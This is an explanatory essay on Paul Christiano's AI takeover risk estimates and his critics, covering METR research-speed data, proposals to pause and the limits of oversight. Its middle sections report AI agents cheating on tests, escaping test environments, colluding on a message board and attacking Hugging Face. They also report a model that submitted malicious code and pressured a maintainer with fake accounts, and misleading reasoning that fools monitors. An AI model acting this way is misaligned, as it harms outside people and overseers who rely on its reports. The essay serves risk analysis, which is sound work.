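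November's estimates are harder to explain by dates alone. Even if powerful AI were certain to arrive within three years, a 22% risk of takeover after arrival could not produce a 50% risk overall. A better comparison is the 50% risk that Christiano gave in 2023 for takeover if nobody tried to avoid it, but that also requires powerful AI to be certain to arrive in time. With a 70% chance of arrival, the risk after arrival would have to be about 71%. Developers racing as fast as possible would presumably still do some safety work, so this suggests that Christiano now thinks a rushed transition is more dangerous than he did in 2023.

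The calculation has several weaknesses. The 22% includes takeovers that happen years after powerful AI arrives, which would mostly fall outside a three-year period, so the required chance of arrival could be higher than 68%. It could also be lower, because AI systems might take over before they make human labor obsolete. Christiano's 2023 numbers were also too rough for the difference between a 22% risk and a 30% risk to mean much.

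A bigger problem is that the risk depends on the date. The 22% was an average over early and late arrivals. If Christiano always considered early arrivals more dangerous, expecting an earlier date would raise his estimate of the risk after arrival, even if he had learned nothing new about how hard alignment is.

### Does this still count as a slow takeoff?

Under Christiano's 2018 definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. World output has recently been growing at about 3% a year. If superintelligence arrives in November 2027, the four years before it would include three years of ordinary growth, totaling about 9%. Output would then have to grow by 83% in the last year to double over the whole period. Even if growth had been 5% a year in the first three years, the last year would need 73%.

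On that schedule, world output is therefore very unlikely to double over four years before superintelligence arrives. It could still do so afterwards if factories and power stations took a long time to build. For example, output could grow by 3% a year until November 2027 and then by 25% a year for three years. That would count as a slow takeoff, although superintelligence would have existed for most of the four years. This growth would also require people, or the AI systems in charge, to keep the economy running.

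Christiano's one-year scenario is closer to what Yudkowsky expected, with fairly ordinary economic growth until shortly before the end. It also supports Kokotajlo's argument that people could lose control before growth speeds up. But it doesn't contradict Christiano's 2018 view that a slow takeoff was more likely, because he gives superintelligence within a year only about a one-in-three chance. He was also right that weaker AI would come first and be widely useful, though it hasn't yet had much effect on world growth.

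### His record as a forecaster

The best-known test of Christiano's forecasts was his disagreement with Yudkowsky about whether an AI system would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a high school contest. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores by solving five of the six problems.

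Both men had thought this unlikely, but Yudkowsky had given it at least twice the probability that Christiano had. The result is therefore modest evidence for Yudkowsky's view of AI progress over Christiano's. Someone who had considered the two views equally plausible would now favor Yudkowsky's by about two to one.

Christiano has also repeatedly moved his dates earlier. In 2021 he gave a 5 to 10% chance that AI would take over most jobs within ten years, and by November 2026 he gave a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year. A forecaster who uses evidence well should revise in both directions, so repeated revisions in one direction suggest that Christiano's earlier dates were too late.

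Most forecasters also underestimated recent AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated it the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that progress those leaders expected in six months tended to take six to 18. If OpenAI's 18-month prediction for automating AI research is off by the same proportion, automation would take 18 to 54 months and finish between March 2028 and March 2031.

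Christiano said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that he was generally happy with many of his past predictions about AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thought that AI had progressed faster than even people who expected fast progress had predicted. This record does not test Christiano's estimates of takeover itself, because a forecaster can expect AI to progress too slowly and still be too pessimistic about whether people can control it.

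### The proposal to pause

Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. He told Patel that they should stop "right now". The pause would cover both pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data, and reinforcement learning.

Christiano argued that poor security removes the option of slowing down later. Suppose a US company wants to stop because its new systems are becoming dangerous. If China has already stolen the models or the methods behind them, it can continue after the company stops, so the US government may feel it has to go on with development it considers unsafe. Christiano called this one of the most likely routes to an extremely bad situation. He therefore thought that improving algorithms under current security was bad for US national security, even though people often defend fast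 progress as a way to stay ahead of China.

He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of OpenAI and Anthropic. They reached internal messages or, at OpenAI, shared code, and had enough access to extract most of the companies' work on algorithms. A foreign intelligence service could presumably do at least as well.

Improving security would take months, possibly six to 12. Christiano sees a severe risk of takeover in that same period, so companies that wait for a clear danger sign before they start may not have time to finish. Gibbs reported a similar argument from the lectures, where he said that AI could go from moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months and that "our brakes are not good enough".

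In Toronto, Christiano described a broader slowdown, which would include not training "bigger, smarter models" such as GPT-7. Under the podcast proposal, a company could still train a larger model with its existing methods. Under both proposals, people could keep using the AI they already have.

Christiano admitted that few people share his view. He thought a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one, but he did not say whether anyone at either company supported one.

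## Where others disagree, and the evidence on each point

Christiano's estimates fall between those of two groups of critics. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. Their organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, likewise writes in *The Problem* (2024) that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction".

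MIRI argues that AI will not stop improving when it reaches human level. In Go, AI went within a year from never having won a match against any professional to never losing one against the strongest. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to pursue the wrong goals, because training rewards behavior without controlling which goals produce it. Evolution favored people who had many children, but people ended up wanting other things. Most goals would give an AI system a reason to remove humans, who could interfere with its plans and use resources it wants. Developers would have little chance to learn from mistakes, because a method that works on a weak system may fail on a much stronger one, and nobody could undo that failure.

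MIRI's claim is stronger than Christiano's, because he thinks AI systems might take over and leave people alive. But it is conditional, so someone could agree with MIRI about present methods and still give a low overall risk if they expected the methods to change or governments to step in.

A critic who reviewed the book put the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%. The critic thinks five things would all have to happen: people build superintelligence (90%), ordinary training fails to align it (30%), researchers then fail to find a solution (30%), no earlier disaster frightens people into stopping (about 50%), and the AI is able to kill everyone (80%). Multiplying these gives about 3%, close to the critic's figure.

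Each percentage assumes that the earlier steps have gone wrong, so multiplying them is valid. But a commenter objected that mistakes in the estimates are probably correlated. If ordinary training fails, alignment is probably harder than the critic thought, and researchers are less likely to find a solution. Increasing the researchers' chance of failure from 30% to 70%, and the chance that no disaster stops development from 50% to 75%, would raise the total to 11%.

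The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question the view of AI as a potential superintelligence. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without becoming anything like a separate species. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said this is still the right way to think about AI's effects unless something breaks the pattern, such as AI that improves itself.

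Kapoor and Narayanan published their latest full statement, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, in September 2026. They were cautiously optimistic that AI control, meaning security measures that limit what an AI agent can do, could keep pace with agents' capabilities. They wanted companies to be liable for their agents' actions and to prepare for specific dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They also admitted that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity.

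### Is takeover the default?

In the comments on Christiano's 2023 post, a reader put the chance of things going badly at 95% or more unless society changed radically. The reader thought building powerful AI was probably somewhat easier than aligning it. Christiano disputed that estimate and gave takeover about a 50% chance if nobody made any policy effort to avoid it. He thought companies might solve the problem just by trying to make a good product, or because their employees were modestly concerned.

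The two estimates rest on different assumptions. Christiano later said that his 50% was only for takeover by AI systems that humans build, and that he put this risk at 15% after allowing for prevention. He thought an eventual takeover might be 80 to 90% likely if nobody *ever* tried to prevent it. The reader explained that their 95% assumed that whatever people tried would be insufficient.

Christiano still thought they had a real disagreement. He said he had very little idea how serious the problem would be, and no argument had yet persuaded him that takeover was a very strong default. He had little sympathy for confidence in either direction, but he said that someone who was sure the problem was real and hard could reasonably give takeover probabilities twice as high as his. The arithmetic supports this. If prevention lowers the risk from 50% to 15%, it works in 70% of the cases where it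 is needed. If it worked equally often for someone who started at 95%, the remaining risk would be about 29%, roughly twice Christiano's 15%.

Some evidence from real systems came in 2026, when some of the AI agents OpenAI was evaluating on a difficult task broke out of their test environments. Jackson and Ford (2026) reported in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that around 1,200 agents used a message board to help one another cheat. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face to try to get the answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company first saw this mainly as a security problem but later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

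A second incident happened in July at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. During a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Nobody had asked it to attack anyone outside the test. AISI (2026) reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that the attack did no real-world harm.

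Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the scenario in simulation to find out why. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was worse in Mythos 5.

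These results count against the hope that ordinary training is enough. AISI found that telling Mythos 5 its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. This finding weakens the case made by the critic who gave 2.6%, who had argued that existing models are friendly and that they misbehave in tests because they are confused about what people want, so a clear request is enough to stop them.

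The incidents are weaker evidence for takeover, because in both cases the agents seem to have been trying to do well on the test they were given. An agent that cheats on a task has no reason to continue once the task is over, whereas an influence-seeking system would try to keep whatever access it had gained. Christiano worries that the training that produces the first kind of agent could also produce the second. The incidents make this more plausible but don't show that it has happened.

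There is also no clear trend from older to newer models. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), OpenAI's newer model attacked more often than two earlier ones. AISI had switched off the safeguards designed to block such attacks, so the result measures what the model attempts rather than what customers could make it do. Newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 in AISI's reruns, but they also said more often that they were being tested.

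People who think takeover is the default should become less confident if attack rates keep falling in more capable models, even when the models believe nobody is testing them. For people who expect ordinary training to work, the strongest evidence against their view would be an agent that kept hidden access after finishing its task, or saved that access for a later task.

### Would automated research lead to an explosion?

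The most widely cited evidence on this is METR's measure of time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly software, are doubling about every 3.6 months. They have risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours. If this continued, the horizon would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about 22 months, in the fall of 2028.

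The trend in METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. At the current pace, an error that size would move a forecast date by only about four months.

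It's harder to tell whether METR's tasks resemble real research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often the company's agents succeeded at work its own researchers gave them, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported the results. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents' success rate without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

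Agents fail at more than half of OpenAI's three-hour tasks, while the best public models succeed at half of METR's 27-hour tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found that, at an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. He argued that benchmarks favor tasks a computer can grade, and that real work is messier.

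If the gap stayed at 33 times, the delay would be about 18 months, because five doublings at 3.6 months each would close it. Naam thinks the gap is growing, which would mean a much longer delay. Some of the gap may come from researchers giving agents tasks that nobody could complete, an objection Naam discusses.

Agents are also weaker where success is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that the speedup might not extend to harder-to-verify work. An intelligence explosion would need AI to choose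 research directions well, and those choices are hard to verify.

More direct evidence comes from inside Anthropic, though outsiders can't check much of it. METR estimated that AI capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarizes METR's view that AI's own work probably caused most of the speedup and that no bottleneck was yet visible. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

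Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, explained why faster research doesn't have to lead to an explosion. Better AI provides more research labor, which increases total research effort, which produces better AI. Progress accelerates by itself only if each pass through this loop produces a larger improvement than the last. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 1% improvement in AI gives 2% more labor, which adds 1.2% to total effort, which improves AI by a further 1.1%, so progress speeds up. If a shortage of computing power for experiments meant that the extra labor added only 0.8% to total effort, the further improvement would be about 0.7%, and progress would slow down.

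Davidson thought METR's findings were strong evidence that full automation would come soon, but only moderate evidence for an explosion afterward. Research at Anthropic had already doubled in speed without a matching acceleration in computing power, which rules out the strictest version of the argument that computing power is a bottleneck. A shortage of computing power could still hold research back later, once labor has grown much further. Davidson also thought that automating AI research would probably make progress two to three times as fast even without an explosion, and that society could not handle that pace.

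Another objection is that revenue growth is slowing, which came up on Patel's November podcast. If AI progress had doubled in speed, one might expect sales to accelerate too. But revenue is an indirect measure, because a better research assistant inside a company earns nothing until the company sells a better product, and customers need time to find uses for it. Slow revenue growth could matter more by limiting computing power, since companies that earn less than they expected may have less to spend on the experiments that the feedback loop requires.

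Skeptics should change their minds if AI progress accelerates to well over twice its old pace while computing power grows at its usual rate, especially if agents also become good at choosing research directions. If AI labor inside the companies keeps multiplying but progress stays at about twice the old pace, that would be a good reason to doubt that an explosion is coming.

### Would people notice the danger and slow down?

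Kapoor and Narayanan are fairly hopeful that people would notice AI becoming dangerous. They think the 2026 incidents support what they call the continuity hypothesis, that the danger grows gradually enough for people to see it. The agents were far from causing serious harm and still bad at hiding what they did when their behavior became public. The public reacted fiercely even though the harm was fairly small.

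However, as Christiano argued in 2019, catching the clumsy systems doesn't show that there are no patient ones. OpenAI was slow to catch even the clumsy ones. Jackson and Ford reported that it missed several chances, beginning in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using a message board. Outside investigators published their detailed findings in late August. A three-month delay might be acceptable for most accidents but would be very long during an intelligence explosion.

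Oversight could also weaken. Piper (2026) argued in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* that AI companies intend to have hundreds of thousands of agents doing research, far more than people can watch. If 1,000 researchers supervised 200,000 agents, each agent would get less than two and a half minutes of human attention in an eight-hour day. The researchers would mostly be reading reports written by the systems they were supposed to check. Järviniemi and colleagues also found that a monitor reading a model's reasoning may be misled when the model gives invalid justifications for its actions.

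Kapoor and Narayanan replied to such worries that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. This gives more reason for confidence in the methods than in the companies, since OpenAI did not use those methods.

People would have to act on the danger as well as notice it. The critic who gave 2.6% thought a dramatic warning had roughly even odds of stopping development, and pointed out that Chernobyl turned people against nuclear power despite its low risks. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that there may be warnings, but say people must prepare in advance to use them. They note that the COVID pandemic did not lead to stricter safety rules for laboratories. Chernobyl may be too favorable a comparison, because nuclear power had substitutes and no rival country gained a decisive military advantage by keeping its reactors running.

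In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), Yudkowsky proposed an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. This goes much further than the pause on better algorithms that Christiano wants. Some people inside AI companies also want to slow down. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026), Kahn reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. OpenAI published an account of how AI was speeding up its research that same weekend.

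Outsiders could test whether companies would notice a misbehaving agent by planting one and timing how long the company takes to find it. If companies still find the agents quickly as the agents become more capable, that should reassure people who doubt that anyone would notice. Optimists about a slowdown should worry if every company carries on at the same speed after another serious incident. Pessimists should reconsider if a company or government stops a valuable project because of a warning and its competitors do not take its place.

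### Do the probabilities mean anything?

A reader of Christiano's 2023 post worked out their own numbers in the comments. They gave a 60% chance that people would solve alignment before AI could take over, and a 40% chance that takeover would come first. They also allowed a 10% chance of catastrophic misuse and a 33% chance that events would not fit any of these categories. Together, these estimates gave a 24% chance of takeover, close to Christiano's 22%.

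The reader concluded that the numbers were similar mostly because explicit probabilities carry so little information on this subject, rather than because two people had independently confirmed the same risk. People who are unsure whether a problem is serious will tend to pick something between 10 and 50%, whatever their reasons.

Christiano largely agreed. He said his probabilities added little except as a way of quantifying a basic stance. His stance was that AI takeover could really happen, that the world would be changing very fast by then, and that the world was fairly robust against extinction but not against takeover. He had published the numbers largely to clear up confusion over his podcast remarks. The reader replied that they agreed with all of this.

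The numbers still help distinguish very different views. If one person says 2.6% and another says 95%, asking each for the steps in their reasoning can show where they disagree. The numbers are much less useful for small differences. MIRI quotes Geoffrey Hinton as giving a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years, and also as saying he thinks the existential threat is more than 50%. These may answer slightly different questions, but a reader who saw only one would get a very different impression of his views.

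Doubt about a low estimate is not a reason to round it down to zero, because the true figure could be much higher but only slightly lower. The critic who gave 2.6% used the example of someone who starts at 1% and then considers that they might be wrong. If they give a 90% chance that 1% is right, an 8% chance that the true figure is zero and a 2% chance that it is 30%, their average rises to 1.5%.

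Takeover forecasts are also very hard to test. Suppose one person puts the risk at 10% a year and another puts it at 1%. The first gives a year without a takeover a 90% chance and the second gives it 99%, so such a year favors the second person's estimate by only 1.1 to 1. It would take more than seven years without a takeover to favor that estimate by two to one. If a takeover did happen, there might be nobody left to compare the forecasts.

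Forecasters of AI takeover can be tested on earlier events, as Christiano and Yudkowsky were on the Mathematical Olympiad. They could also forecast how often the next models will attack outsiders in AISI's simulations, or how much faster AI research will be in a year. If those who give high risks of takeover, or those who give low ones, are consistently better at such questions, people who distrust these probabilities should take them more seriously. If neither group does better, or if rewording a question greatly changes the same person's answer, there would be little reason to prefer one person's number to another's.
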